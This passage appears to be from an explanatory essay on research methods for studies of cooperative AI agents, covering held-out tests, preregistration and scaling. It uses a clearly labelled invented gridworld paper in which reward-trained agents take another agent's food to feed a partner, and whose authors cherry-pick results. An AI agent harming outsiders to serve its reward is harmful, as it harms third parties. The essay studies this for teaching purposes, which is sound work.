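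The International Network recommends using separate material for tuning and for the final test. It calls failing to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the kind of tuning it covers. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the test items for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until tuning is over. In a gridworld, this would mean setting aside some maps and partners for the final test. It also regards preregistration as best practice, which means writing down and agreeing on the experiments before running them. If a team preregisters a test of how the agent treats outsiders, it can't drop that test unnoticed when the agent robs them.

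Repeating the experiment with several sizes of network can help show whether the effect weakens or reverses with size. In Leibo and colleagues' two games, larger networks were more aggressive in one and more cooperative in the other, which a test of one size in one game would have missed. Each size needs its own tuning, because otherwise the comparison may show only that small networks are hard to tune. Even then, gridworld networks of three different sizes are all tiny and very different from a language model. A better next step is to test a small language model, then larger ones from the same family.

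Few studies of any kind would meet all these requirements. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies and found that none had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the finding to hold in real use. A gridworld paper with no claims about large models doesn't need that kind of external validity. Navaie's principle is that the strength of a claim should match the evidence for it, so authors can meet it by running more experiments or claiming less.

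*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on methods for understanding what happens inside neural networks, warns that a field that concentrates on toy models may come to reward methods that work only on those models. This is another reason not to stop at small experiments.

### An invented abstract

Bean and colleagues tried out their own recommendations on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics and asked for more clarity where people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. A gridworld paper can stretch its result in the same way, from sharing food to morality. Here is an invented example:

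> **Learning to Care: Emergent Altruism in Artificial Agents.** As AI becomes more powerful, it must learn to care about others. We introduce CompassionNet, which lets an agent feel its partner's hunger. In a food-sharing gridworld, CompassionNet agents spontaneously gave up their own meals, sharing food in 92% of episodes, compared with 4% for selfish agents. Our results show that altruism can emerge in artificial agents, and they offer a scalable path to moral AI.

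A reviewer reads the rest of the paper and asks the authors for a few more experiments, with these results, which are also invented:

| Words in the abstract | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| **"feel its partner's hunger"** | The program gives the network the partner's energy level as a number |
| **"spontaneously"** | The reward includes half of any energy the partner gains |
| **"in 92% of episodes"** | This is the best of 40 settings, without two of the ten runs, in which the agents never shared. With those runs included, the figure is 74% |
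| **"compared with 4% for selfish agents"** | The selfish agents had a different reward. On new maps, CompassionNet agents share in 63% of episodes, and agents with the same reward but no CompassionNet share in 61% |
| **"altruism"** | With unfamiliar partners, the agents share in 48% of episodes. If a third agent has a store of food, they take from it in 68% of episodes to feed their partner |
| **"a scalable path to moral AI"** | The authors used one size of network, with 64 units, in a grid of seven squares by seven |

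The new maps matter because the authors had chosen their settings by the results on the old ones, which probably explains part of the fall from 74% to 63%. A gap of two percentage points between the agents with and without CompassionNet could easily be chance. The reviewer suggests this abstract instead:

> **Rewarding a simulated agent for its partner's energy leads it to share food.** We trained agents with 64-unit networks in a seven-by-seven grid. Each agent's reward was its own energy gain plus half its partner's. We tried 40 settings and tested the best one on new maps. Over ten runs, the agents shared food in 63% of episodes. We found no clear benefit from our module, which supplies the partner's energy level, because agents with the same reward but no module shared food in 61%. Our agents shared food with unfamiliar partners in 48% of episodes. When a third agent owned a store of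 food, our agents took from it in 68% of episodes to feed their partners. We did not test language models.

The new version is less exciting, but another team could check every sentence of it. It leaves out claims about caring and morality because the study measured neither.

The sharing, like a success in the easy test, should barely change anyone's opinion of large models. The thefts shouldn't count heavily against the method either. The reward took no account of the third agent, and a 64-unit network trained on no text had no other way to learn that the food belonged to somebody. A large language model has already learned about stealing from text. Researchers would have to train one with the same kind of reward and put somebody else's food within its reach to find out whether that learning would keep it from stealing.
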